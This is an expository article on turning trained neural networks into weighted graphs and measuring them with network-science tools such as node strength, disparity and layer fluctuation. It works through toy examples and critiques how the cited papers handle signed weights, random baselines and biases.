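# Describing the weights of trained neural networks with graph measures

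## How is a neural network turned into a graph?

An artificial neural network computes its output with many simple units, called neurons, and numerical weights on the connections between them. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) and lines that join pairs of them (edges). A neural network can be turned into a graph by making each neuron a vertex and each connection an edge that carries its weight. Network science, the study of large graphs such as airline routes, power grids and scientific collaborations, has many measures for describing such graphs. Since 2018, several research groups have applied these measures to trained neural networks, hoping to learn from the pattern of weights how a network does its job, or at least how well.

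### The feedforward network

Most of this work concerns feedforward networks, in which neurons are arranged in layers and information moves in one direction only. An input layer holds the data, such as one number per pixel of an image. One or more hidden layers transform those numbers, and an output layer gives the answer, such as one score for each kind of object the image might show.

In a fully connected, or dense, network every neuron receives a number from every neuron in the layer before it. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. This total is its pre-activation. An activation function then turns the total into the neuron's activation, the number that it passes on. For a whole layer $l$ the rule is

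$$a^{(l)} = f\left(a^{(l-1)}W^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the row of activations, $b^{(l)}$ the row of biases, and $W^{(l)}$ a matrix with one row for each sending neuron and one column for each receiving neuron. Two activation functions recur in these studies. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\max(0, z)$: it leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Without some such bend in the function, several layers would do no more than a single layer can, because a chain of matrix multiplications is itself one matrix multiplication.

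Training sets the weights and biases, which usually start as small random numbers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and an algorithm based on gradient descent changes the weights and biases in many small steps that reduce the loss. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, separate a network's architecture (how many layers, how many neurons in each) from its parameters (the weights and biases). This distinction matters for the graph because the architecture alone fixes the vertices and edges, and ordinary training changes only the numbers on the edges.

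### The adjacency matrix

A small example shows the translation. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and one output, $y$. Let $x_1$ send to $h_1$ with weight 2 and to $h_2$ with weight −1, let $x_2$ send to $h_1$ with weight 0.5 and to $h_2$ with weight 3, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ send to $y$ with weights 1 and −2. The adjacency matrix of a graph lists every vertex along both sides and records in row $i$, column $j$ the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$. With the vertices in the order $x_1, x_2, h_1, h_2, y$, it is

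$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & W^{(1)} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & W^{(2)} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The block form on the right applies to three-layer networks of any size. The weight matrices sit just above the diagonal because edges run only from one layer to the next, and everything below the diagonal is zero because no edges run backwards. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis, 2018) uses a matrix of the same shape but repeats each weight matrix, transposed, below the diagonal. Its graph has no arrows because it represents a deep belief network, an older kind of model that learns without labels and whose connections work in both directions.

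Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the two-step paths. In the example, the entry of $A^2$ from $x_1$ to $y$ is $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-2) = 4$, and the entry from $x_2$ to $y$ is $0.5 \times 1 + 3 \times (-2) = -5.5$. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) use this to argue for graphs over histograms of the weights, which don't show where each weight sits. Two three-layer networks can have exactly the same distribution of weights but different two-step matrices.

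However, the adjacency matrix does not include the activation function, the biases or the data. Suppose that the hidden neurons are ReLUs, all biases are zero and the output neuron adds up what it receives. For the input (1, 1), both hidden neurons are active and the output is −1.5, which equals the sum of the two-step entries (4 − 5.5). For the input (1, 0), the pre-activation of $h_2$ is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the output is 2 instead of 4, although the adjacency matrix is the same. One way to include the biases is to store them on the vertices, as in the "neural graphs" that *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) describes, which keep the weights on the edges.

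### In what sense the graph is bipartite

Papers in this area often call a neural network a bipartite graph, meaning that its vertices fall into two sets and edges run only between the sets. Two adjacent layers fit this definition. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) points out that any matrix, including any weight matrix, can be read as a complete bipartite graph, with the rows as one set of vertices and the columns as the other.

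*Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the entire network as bipartite. The even-numbered layers form one set of nodes and the odd-numbered layers form the other, and every edge crosses between the sets because it joins neighbouring layers. This description leaves out the order of the layers. *Neural Persistence* (2018) keeps the order by defining a "stratified graph", in which an edge may lead only from one layer to the next.

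A network with skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, no longer fits these descriptions. In the small example, an edge straight from $x_1$ to $y$ would join two layers of the same set and form a triangle with $h_1$, which a bipartite graph cannot contain. A connection from layer 0 to layer 3 would leave the graph bipartite but no longer stratified. Many modern architectures rely on skip connections, but La Malfa and colleagues left residual networks, the best-known family of that kind, to future work.

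### Why degree is useless in a dense layer

Network science usually starts from degree, the number of edges at a vertex. Degree is informative in most real networks because it varies greatly. *The architecture of complex weighted networks*, by Barrat, Barthélémy and colleagues, examined 3,880 airports and found that the average airport had direct flights to about 10 others, while the best connected had 318.

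A dense layer has no such hubs, because all its neurons have the same number of edges. The network that Testolin and colleagues trained on images of handwritten digits had 784 input neurons and hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 edges to the input layer and 500 to the second hidden layer, or 1,284 in all. The architecture sets this degree, and training does not change it.

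There are two usual ways to measure a neuron's connections when all nodes are connected. One is to add up the weights at each neuron, which gives the neuron's strength. The other is thresholding, which means deleting every edge whose weight is below a cutoff and counting the edges that remain. Testolin and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1 for much of their analysis, because without one they would have found only that all nodes connect to all nodes. They called the choice of a cutoff "a delicate operation" and reported that their main results held when they tried values from 0.01 to 0.2.

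The small example shows how much the choice of cutoff matters. Deleting every edge with a weight below 1.5 in absolute value leaves three of the six edges: $x_1$ to $h_1$, $x_2$ to $h_2$, and $h_2$ to $y$. The hidden neurons then differ in degree, which was the aim, but $x_1$ has no path to the output, although the trained network responds strongly to it. A cutoff of 0.75 removes only one edge and leaves both inputs connected to the output. A graph measure computed after thresholding therefore depends on the cutoff as well as the network, so a result is trustworthy only if it holds across a range of cutoffs.

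A less drastic option is to count edges by sign. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues, 2025) treats each layer as a signed bipartite graph and gives each neuron a positive degree and a negative degree. In the example, $h_1$ has two positive incoming edges, while $h_2$ has one of each sign. This method needs no cutoff, and the degrees vary within a dense layer, but a weight of 0.001 counts the same as a weight of 3 if both have the same sign.

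### Edges from weights or edges from activity

Everything so far concerns a structural graph, whose edges come from the weights. A second tradition keeps the neurons as vertices and draws the edges from what the neurons do. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, give a precise definition of such a functional graph. They run a dataset through the trained network and record for each neuron $v$ the list $A_v$ of its activations, one for each input. Any two neurons then get an edge with the value

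$$d(v_i, v_j) = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(A_{v_i}, A_{v_j})|,$$

where corr is the Pearson correlation. Neurons that rise and fall together, or in exact opposition, are at distance 0. Neurons whose activations never change drop out.

The resulting graph has little in common with the network's wiring. Its edges have no direction, and it joins neurons of the same layer, which are not connected in the network. It also depends on the data. In the small example, the activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ have a correlation of about 0.05 over the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the two neurons look unrelated. Without the input (0, 0), the correlation is −0.58, even though the weights are the same.

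Functional graphs come from brain research, where scientists infer links between regions whose signals vary together over time. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea directly, using the words of a text in place of the moments in a brain scan. Despite the word "structural" in its title, *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also builds functional graphs, using correlations between activations, and distinguishes them from "a literal wiring diagram".

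Correlation does not show that one neuron influences another, so some researchers have looked for edges that do show influence. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) changes the input so that the activity of a chosen group of neurons fades, then draws a link from that group to any other neuron whose activity changes significantly as a result. In two very small trained networks, this gave structures with up to 365 linked groups of neurons, compared with at most 23 in versions Bleher designed by hand. Networks with random weights gave structures of comparable size, so size did not indicate learning. A comparison with random weights is worth making for any graph of a trained network, including structural graphs, because an untrained network can also be represented as a graph.

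### Convolutional and recurrent layers

Dense layers translate into graphs with no effort. Two other common kinds of layer need some preparation.

A convolutional layer, common in image processing, slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Reduced to one dimension, a kernel (2, −1) moving over four pixels yields three outputs: $2x_1 - x_2$, $2x_2 - x_3$ and $2x_3 - x_4$. As a weight matrix, with pixels as rows and outputs as columns, this is

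$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A convolution can be written as an ordinary layer using a Toeplitz matrix, which has constant diagonals, but most of the matrix's entries are zero. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and a kernel of 3 by 3, the matrix has about 530,000 entries, of which only about 6,000 are edges, and those edges share nine different weights. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory*, reject the full matrix for large networks because the resources it needs grow quadratically. They work patch by patch instead, linking each output neuron only to the pixels that the kernel covers at that position.

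Both routes describe the same graph, which differs from a dense one in two ways that matter for the measures. Degree now varies with position, since pixels at the border have fewer edges than pixels in the middle, but training still doesn't affect it. All the outputs of one kernel also have identical incoming weights, so those neurons can't be told apart by comparing these weights.

Recurrent layers process sequences, such as sentences, one step at a time, and each step takes the layer's previous activations as part of its input, so the graph of such a layer contains loops. La Malfa and colleagues remove the loops by unrolling the network in time. They make one copy of the layer for each step and draw the recurrent weights as edges from each copy to the next. This gives an ordinary layered graph with the same weights repeated at every step.

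Sharma and colleagues keep the loops in the graph. Their adjacency matrix has an extra block on the diagonal for the hidden-to-hidden weights, $W_{hh}$, and powers of the matrix represent the passage of time. A signal that arrives two steps before the end must cross four edges to affect the final output: one into the hidden layer, two within it, and one out. On a task in which small networks averaged groups of inputs, the sum over paths of all relevant lengths had a correlation of 0.99 with the ideal map from inputs to outputs, compared with 0.24 for $W_{hh}$ alone. Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself, because hidden neurons have no natural order and the correlation could miss a block pattern among them if they were shuffled. Still, the path sums use only the weights, so a structural graph can hold information about the computation that its individual edges do not show.

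### Where the approach came from

Newman wrote in *Analysis of weighted networks* in 2004 that physicists had mostly avoided weighted networks because unweighted ones were easier to study. He proposed treating a weighted edge as several parallel unweighted edges so that existing methods would still apply. Barrat and colleagues introduced measures designed for weighted networks. In their airport network, the weight of an edge was the number of seats available between two airports, and the strength of an airport was the sum of the weights of its edges, in effect its traffic. *Modeling the evolution of weighted networks* presents strength as the natural generalisation of degree.

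Whether strength added anything to degree depended on the network. Among physicists who had written papers together, Barrat and colleagues found that strength was roughly proportional to degree, so the two carried the same information. Among airports, strength grew faster, roughly as degree to the power 1.5, because flights between large airports also had more seats. Dense neural networks are an extreme case because all neurons in a layer have the same degree, so any difference between them has to come from the weights. These weights are often negative, unlike counts of seats or joint papers, which causes problems later.

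Physicists were already interested in the wiring of neural networks by then. *Influence of topology on the performance of a neural network* is one of several studies from around 2003 on attractor networks, which store patterns as stable states. In 2018, Testolin and colleagues studied a deep belief network, and La Malfa and colleagues credit them as the first to interpret deep learning models in this way. Work on small wiring patterns followed in 2020. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks* (2021) then applied measures of weights, neurons and layers to networks during training.

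By 2022 the field had results but no agreed terms, and La Malfa and colleagues set out to supply a "vocabulary". Earlier work had studied advanced measures such as small wiring patterns, but they wanted to settle the basic correspondences between neural networks and graphs first. Their list covers three levels: the mean and variance of the weights in a layer, the strength of single neurons, and the fluctuation of strength across a layer. They also included a neuron's pre-activation and activation, which depend on the input data and therefore cannot be computed from a graph of the weights alone.

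## What do node strength and the related measures compute?

The measures that La Malfa and colleagues collected are sums, averages and standard deviations of weights. Working them out by hand on a network of five neurons shows what information each measure keeps and loses.

### The weights of a layer

The simplest description treats a layer's weights as a bag of numbers. If $m$ neurons send to $n$ neurons through the weights $w_{ij}$, the mean and variance of the layer's weights are

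$$\mu = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w_{ij}-\mu)^2.$$

The small network of the previous section has first-layer weights 2, −1, 0.5 and 3, with mean 1.125 and variance 2.30. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks* uses the mean and variance of a layer's weights as signs of how training is going. Weights that do not grow often indicate over-regularisation, too heavy a penalty on large weights. If the weights grow too much, the network may overfit, fitting its training examples but doing badly on new ones. Neither measure depends on which neuron a weight belongs to, so shuffling the weights within the layer would leave both unchanged.

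### The strength of a neuron

Node strength brings the neurons back in. For neuron $k$, the in-strength is the sum of its incoming weights, the out-strength is the sum of its outgoing weights, and the total strength is the sum of the two:

$$s_{\mathrm{in},k} = \sum_{i} w_{ik}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{out},k} = \sum_{j} w_{kj}, \qquad s_k = s_{\mathrm{in},k} + s_{\mathrm{out},k}.$$

A neuron's in-strength is the sum of its column in the adjacency matrix, and its out-strength is the sum of its row. In the small network, the hidden neuron $h_1$ has in-strength 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, out-strength 1 and total strength 3.5. The hidden neuron $h_2$ has in-strength 2, out-strength −2 and total strength 0.

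*Characterizing Learning Dynamics* interprets an unusually high total strength as a strong signal passing through the neuron, and suggests that a neuron with a weak or null signal could be pruned (removed to make the network smaller). In the small network, $h_2$ would be the neuron to prune, because its total strength is zero. But the absolute values of its three weights add up to 6, compared with 3.5 for $h_1$. Removing $h_2$ would change the output for the input (1, 1) from −1.5 to 2.5.

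Node strength was designed for positive weights. When weights are signed, positive and negative ones can cancel in the sum. This cannot happen in the airport network of Barrat and colleagues, where the weights are numbers of seats on flights and so are never negative. *Characterization and Modeling of weighted networks*, by Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues, is explicitly limited to weights that are zero or positive and equal in both directions, and a trained neural network meets neither condition.

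### A network whose strengths cancel

A network that computes the distance between two numbers makes the problem plain. Its function is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = |x_1 - x_2|.$$

The construction is a two-input version of the identity $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the absolute value as a simple example of a function that a network cannot compute without its activation function. The first hidden neuron receives $x_1$ with weight 1 and $x_2$ with weight −1. The second receives them with weights −1 and 1. Both connect to the output with weight 1, and all biases are zero.

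For the input (3, 1), the pre-activations are 2 and −2, the ReLU turns the second into zero, and the output is 2. For (1, 3), the pre-activations are −2 and 2, and the output is again 2. One of the two hidden neurons is active whenever the inputs differ, and the inputs affect the output only through these neurons.

Both hidden neurons have in-strength 1 − 1 = 0. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have out-strength 0, and the mean weight of the first layer is also 0. Multiplying all four first-layer weights by 100 would make the output a hundred times larger, but all of these values would stay at 0. They would also stay at 0 if the four weights were set to zero, which would make the output 0 for every input. In-strength therefore does not distinguish this network from one whose output is always 0. The variance of the weights does, since it is 1 in the original network and 0 when all four weights are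 zero.

Each hidden neuron here has a total strength of 1, which looks better, but that 1 comes entirely from the outgoing weight. It can also become any other positive number without changing the output, because of rescaling symmetry, the freedom to move a positive factor from a ReLU neuron's outgoing weights to its incoming ones.

### When in-strength predicts a neuron's response

In-strength does have an exact meaning. A neuron's pre-activation is $z_k = \sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k$, where $a_i$ are the activations that reach it and $b_k$ is its bias. If every $a_i$ equals 1, the sum becomes the in-strength, so

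$$s_{\mathrm{in},k} = z_k(1, 1, \ldots, 1) - b_k.$$

A neuron's in-strength is its response to an input of all ones, minus the bias. For the first hidden layer of a network that reads images, with pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that input is a blank white image. The neurons of the distance network output zero for an input of all ones because the two numbers in the input are equal.

Real data contain few blank white images, so the average response is more useful. Averaging over a dataset gives

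$$\mathbb{E}[z_k] = \sum_i \mu_i w_{ik} + b_k,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of input $i$. When all inputs have the same mean $\mu_a$, this simplifies to $\mu_a s_{\mathrm{in},k} + b_k$, and the neurons with the highest in-strength have the highest average pre-activation, apart from differences in bias. When the means differ, a second term appears:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_k] = \bar\mu\, s_{\mathrm{in},k} + \sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)\, w_{ik} + b_k,$$

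with $\bar\mu$ for the average of the $\mu_i$. The extra term is large when a neuron puts its positive weights on inputs that are usually high and its negative weights on inputs that are usually low, or the reverse. Take a neuron with weights 3 and −1, in-strength 2 and no bias. If both inputs average 0.5, its mean pre-activation is 1. If they average 0.1 and 0.9, it is −0.6, with the opposite sign from the in-strength. Images of handwritten digits are a case of this kind, because pixels near the border are almost always black and pixels near the centre are often white.

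In machine learning, *Linearly Constrained Weights* (Kutsuna, 2024) reaches the same relation by expressing a neuron's mean pre-activation through the angle between its weights and the mean input. If all inputs have the same mean, this is the angle between the weights and the all-ones vector, which in-strength determines for weights of a given norm. Kutsuna illustrates the effect by multiplying a 100-by-100 matrix of random weights between −1 and 1 by a 100-by-100 matrix of random activations between 0 and 1. The product, which holds the pre-activations of 100 neurons for 100 inputs, shows horizontal stripes because some neurons respond strongly to nearly every input and others to almost none, even though both matrices are random.

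How strong such stripes are depends on the inputs. If the inputs to a neuron are independent, with equal means $\mu_a$ and equal variances $\sigma_a^2$, its pre-activation varies from one input to the next with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_k) = \sigma_a^2 \sum_i w_{ik}^2.$$

*Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (Brock, De and Smith, 2021) gives this formula and the one for the mean. The variance depends on squared weights, so their signs don't affect it. For a layer of independent random weights centred on zero, the two formulas imply that differences in in-strength account for a share $\mu_a^2/(\mu_a^2 + \sigma_a^2)$ of all variation in the pre-activations. In Kutsuna's example, where the activations have mean 0.5 and variance 1/12, that share is 75%, which is why the stripes are so visible. The share is $1/\pi$, or about 32%, for activations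 produced by applying a ReLU to standard normal numbers, the case that Brock and colleagues work through, and it is zero for inputs centred on zero.

In-strength predicts a neuron's response well when the neuron's inputs have similar means, when those means are far from zero compared with the spread around them, and when biases are small or similar. It predicts the average response, not the response to a particular input. The inputs' means may also become less similar during training. In a ten-layer sigmoid network, Kutsuna found that every neuron's activations were around 0.5 at the start, but differed more between neurons after ten passes through the training data.

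Kutsuna and Brock et al. both treated the effect as a nuisance and removed it. Kutsuna constrained the incoming weights of every neuron to sum to zero during training, and found that this made sigmoid networks with several dozen layers trainable. Brock et al. subtracted the mean from each filter's weights throughout training, which also makes them sum to zero. The resulting residual networks, as deep as 288 layers, matched or beat networks with batch normalisation (a standard method of rescaling activations during training) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every neuron in those convolutional layers has in-strength 0, except at the image border, where part of the kernel falls outside the picture. A strong image classifier can therefore work with almost no information in its in-strengths. Networks trained without the constraint might still store information there, but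 finding out would require measuring them.

### Keeping the signs apart

The obvious remedy for cancellation is to add up positive and negative weights separately. Jankowski and colleagues define, for the edges at a neuron,

$$s_k^+ = \sum_{w > 0} w, \qquad s_k^- = \sum_{w < 0} |w|.$$

A neuron's ordinary in-strength is its positive in-strength minus its negative in-strength, $s^+ - s^-$. The sum $s^+ + s^-$ is the absolute strength, the total size of the incoming weights regardless of sign. Each hidden neuron of the distance network has a positive in-strength of 1 and a negative in-strength of 1.

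If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, as scaled pixels and the outputs of sigmoid neurons do, $s^+$ and $s^-$ determine the range of a neuron's pre-activation. Without the bias, the minimum is $-s^-$, reached when the inputs with negative weights are 1 and the others are 0, and the maximum is $s^+$, reached in the opposite case. Absolute strength is the width of this range, and ordinary in-strength is twice its midpoint. A neuron with $s^+ = s^- = 1$ and a neuron with $s^+ = s^- = 100$ therefore have the same in-strength, but the second neuron's range is a hundred times as wide.

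Absolute strength has a longer history in machine learning than in network science. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) ranks the filters of a convolutional layer by the sum of their absolute weights and removes those with the lowest sums, on the grounds that these filters tend to produce weak activations. A filter with weights 3 and −3 scores 6 in this ranking, whereas its ordinary in-strength would be 0.

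de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, also add up absolute weights, but divide each neuron's sum by the total for the whole layer. The in-fraction $\Omega_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the neuron's share of all the absolute weight entering its layer, and the out-fraction $\Omega_{\mathrm{out}}$ is its share of all the absolute weight leaving it. Their product,

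$$r_k = \Omega_{\mathrm{in},k} \cdot \Omega_{\mathrm{out},k},$$

which they call nodal connectivity, is high only for a neuron that is well connected on both sides. Because the fractions are shares, multiplying every weight in a layer by 10 does not change them. In a layer of $N$ neurons with evenly spread weight, every neuron has $r_k = 1/N^2$. A layer-wide summary, the amplitude $N\sum_k r_k$, equals 1 in that even case and $N$ when all the weight passes through a single neuron.

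The table sets these measures side by side for the two small networks.

| Measure | $h_1$, small network | $h_2$, small network | Either hidden neuron, distance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-strength | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Out-strength | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total strength | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive in-strength | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative in-strength | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In-fraction | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Out-fraction | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
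| Nodal connectivity | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Total strength is much higher for $h_1$ than for $h_2$, while nodal connectivity is more than three times higher for $h_2$. The rankings differ because $h_2$ has a large positive sum of incoming weights and an equally large negative sum of outgoing weights. Even with the signs separated, a sum over a neuron's edges cannot show which input a weight comes from. The two hidden neurons of the distance network share a column of the table because they have the same value on every measure, but one is active when $x_1$ is larger and the other when $x_2$ is larger.

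### Disparity and layer fluctuation

Strength gives the size of a neuron's total but not how evenly its edges share it. In network science, disparity measures this. For a vertex with $k$ edges, Barthélemy and colleagues define it as

$$Y_2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\frac{w_j}{s}\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is the strength. Four edges of weight 1 each carry a quarter of the strength, so disparity is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. Weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.94. In general, disparity runs from $1/k$, when all weights are equal, to 1, when one edge carries everything. Barthélemy and colleagues mention a use in metabolic networks, where it helped to identify dominant chemical reactions.

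If a node's strength is divided among its $k$ edges uniformly at random, the expected disparity is $2/(k+1)$, according to *The multiscale self-similarity of the weighted human brain connectome* (2024), a study of connections between brain regions. For large $k$ this is about twice the minimum of $1/k$, so a disparity of $2/k$ does not indicate a dominant edge.

With mixed signs the scale breaks down. Take a neuron with two incoming weights, 3 and −2.9. Its in-strength is 0.1, and its disparity is

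$$\left(\frac{3}{0.1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{-2.9}{0.1}\right)^2 = 900 + 841 = 1{,}741,$$

although the measure should never exceed 1. Changing the second weight to −2.99 raises the result to 179,401, and at −3 the formula divides by zero. The upper limit of 1 depends on the fact that the squares of non-negative numbers cannot add up to more than the square of their sum. With numbers of both signs the sum can be tiny while the squares stay large. Disparity then mostly measures how closely the weights happen to cancel, and the two neurons of the distance network have no disparity at all, because their in-strength is zero.

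*Characterizing Learning Dynamics* points out this problem and proposes layer fluctuation instead. For a layer of $n$ neurons with strengths $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and average strength $\bar s$, it is

$$Y = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(s_k - \bar s)^2}.$$

Layer fluctuation is the standard deviation of the strengths of the neurons in one layer. It is defined for any weights because it never divides by a strength. The papers use the letter $Y$ for both layer fluctuation and disparity, but disparity compares the edges of one neuron. To keep comparing edges, it would be enough to compute disparity from the absolute values of the weights. The weights 3 and −2.9 then give a disparity of 0.50, which correctly describes two edges of nearly equal size.

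Layer fluctuation has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the weights. Because positive and negative weights can cancel in the node strengths, it is 0 in the distance network, the same as in a network whose weights are all zero. It also depends on which strength is used. In the small network, the total strengths 3.5 and 0 give a fluctuation of 1.75, whereas the in-strengths 2.5 and 2 give 0.25. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics* uses total strength, while the 2024 paper by La Malfa and colleagues treats incoming and outgoing strength separately, so their values are not comparable.

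### What an untrained network looks like

Node strengths in a trained network mean little without a baseline, because random weights also produce neurons with high and low strength. La Malfa and colleagues (2022) derive such a baseline for an untrained dense network.

Suppose that each neuron in a layer has $K$ edges in all, incoming and outgoing, and that the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a sum of independent numbers is the sum of their variances, so

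$$\mathrm{Var}(s_k) = K\sigma^2.$$

The strengths are normally distributed if the weights are, and close to normal for other weight distributions when $K$ is large.

The baseline for layer fluctuation takes one more step. Two neurons in the same layer share no edge, so their strengths are independent. Dividing each strength by its standard deviation, $\sigma\sqrt K$, turns the layer into $n$ independent standard normal numbers. A textbook result (Cochran's theorem) states that the squared deviations of $n$ such numbers from their own average add up to a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Since $nY^2$ is the sum of squared deviations of the strengths,

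$$\frac{nY^2}{K\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2_{n-1}.$$

La Malfa and colleagues derive a simpler formula, in which $Y^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. They assume that the layer has as many neurons as each neuron has edges ($n = K$), which is true of few real layers. The two formulas agree under this assumption.

The choice of formula matters, for example, in a network with 784 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which fits images of 28 by 28 pixels in ten classes, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset. Each hidden neuron has $K = 784 + 10 = 794$ edges. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$, the neuron's total strength has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{794} \approx 1.41$. With $n = 64$, the general formula puts the layer fluctuation between about 1.15 and 1.64 in 95% of untrained networks. The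 formula for $n = K$ gives a narrower range, 1.34 to 1.48, so a researcher who relied on it would often mistake chance for an effect of training.

Incoming weights account for 784/794, or 98.7%, of the variance of total strength in this layer. The ten outgoing weights, which determine how the neuron affects the answer, account for the other 1.3%. Total strength is therefore nearly equivalent to in-strength, with a correlation of 0.99, while its correlation with out-strength is only 0.11. Reporting in-strength and out-strength separately prevents the incoming weights from obscuring the outgoing ones.

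Width also distorts comparisons between layers. An output neuron has only 64 edges, so its strength has a standard deviation of 0.40, less than a third of the value in the hidden layer. In a plot of strength by layer, this looks like a sudden narrowing, which La Malfa and colleagues call a bottleneck. They note that their formula reveals bottlenecks even in an untrained network, but a narrowing of this kind reflects only the number of neurons in the neighbouring layers, which is already known from the architecture. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics* acknowledges that different numbers of neurons and links make strengths hard to compare, and keeps the architecture fixed within each population of networks.

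The correction is to divide each strength by $\sigma\sqrt K$. In a trained network $\sigma$ has changed and the mean weight $\mu$ is no longer zero, so the corrected in-strength becomes

$$t_k = \frac{s_{\mathrm{in},k} - K_{\mathrm{in}}\,\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{K_{\mathrm{in}}}},$$

with the mean and standard deviation of the trained layer's own weights and $K_{\mathrm{in}}$ for the number of incoming edges. This amounts to asking how unusual the in-strength would be if someone had shuffled the layer's weights at random. Subtracting the mean matters more than it may seem. If training moves the average weight from 0 to −0.01, a fifth of the starting standard deviation, the average in-strength over 784 edges moves to −7.84, which is more than five standard deviations of the untrained in-strengths. A plot of raw strengths would show a dramatic shift even if every weight had moved by the same small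 amount.

Initialisation can also change the baseline. La Malfa and colleagues derive theirs for adjacent layers that draw their weights from the same distribution. He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, instead sets the variance of a layer's weights to 2 divided by the number of incoming edges. In-strength then starts with a variance of 2 in every layer, whatever the width, but the variance of out-strength still depends on width. In the example, it would be 2 × 10/64, or 0.31, for a hidden neuron. In a convolutional layer, neurons that share a kernel do not have independent in-strengths, so the number to use in the chi-squared formula is closer to the number of kernels than to the number of neurons.

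In the baseline, about 96% of a neuron's weight cancels. The absolute values of 784 normally distributed weights with $\sigma = 0.05$ add up to about 31, while the average absolute value of the in-strength is about 1.1. Cancellation on the scale of the distance network is thus close to normal for a dense layer before training. Cancellation also raises disparity, which exceeds 1 whenever the squared strength is smaller than the sum of the squared weights. This happens to about 68% of neurons in a wide untrained layer.

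Once training begins, the weights change together and are no longer independent. La Malfa and colleagues stress this in arguing for measuring trained networks instead of deriving formulas for them. The baseline is still useful as a null model, since a strength or fluctuation within its range needs no further explanation.

### The measures that depend on the data

The 2022 paper adds two measures that depend on the input, "Neurons Strength" and "Neurons Activation". These are new names for the pre-activation $z_k$ and the activation, which any program that runs the network already computes. "Neurons Strength", a response to data, is easily confused with "Nodes Strength", a sum of weights. The paper's contribution is to compute both quantities for all neurons in a population of trained networks, using inputs drawn from a dataset, and compare their distributions with those of the weight-based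 strengths. The 2024 version used 100 inputs per network.

La Malfa and colleagues call Neurons Strength a more general version of Nodes Strength. The two measures differ only by the bias when every input is 1. For other inputs they can be almost unrelated, and La Malfa and colleagues found no correlation between them in trained networks. In the distance network, both hidden neurons have an in-strength of 0, but their pre-activations can take any value that the difference between the inputs can take.

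The treatment of the bias needs care. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics* leaves it out of node strength. The 2022 paper includes it, but as printed the formula places it inside the sum over incoming edges:

$$s_{\mathrm{in},k} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}(w_{ik} + b_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{ik} + m\,b_k.$$

This counts the bias once for each of the $m$ incoming edges, although a neuron adds it only once. For a neuron with 784 inputs and a bias of 0.1, the formula adds 78.4 to the in-strength, while the untrained weights give the in-strength a standard deviation of 1.40. A plot of strengths computed this way would almost entirely reflect the biases. The 2024 paper repeats the formula, and both papers also add a bias to every weight when computing the variance of a layer's weights. The derivation of the untrained baseline avoids the problem because it sets all biases to zero.

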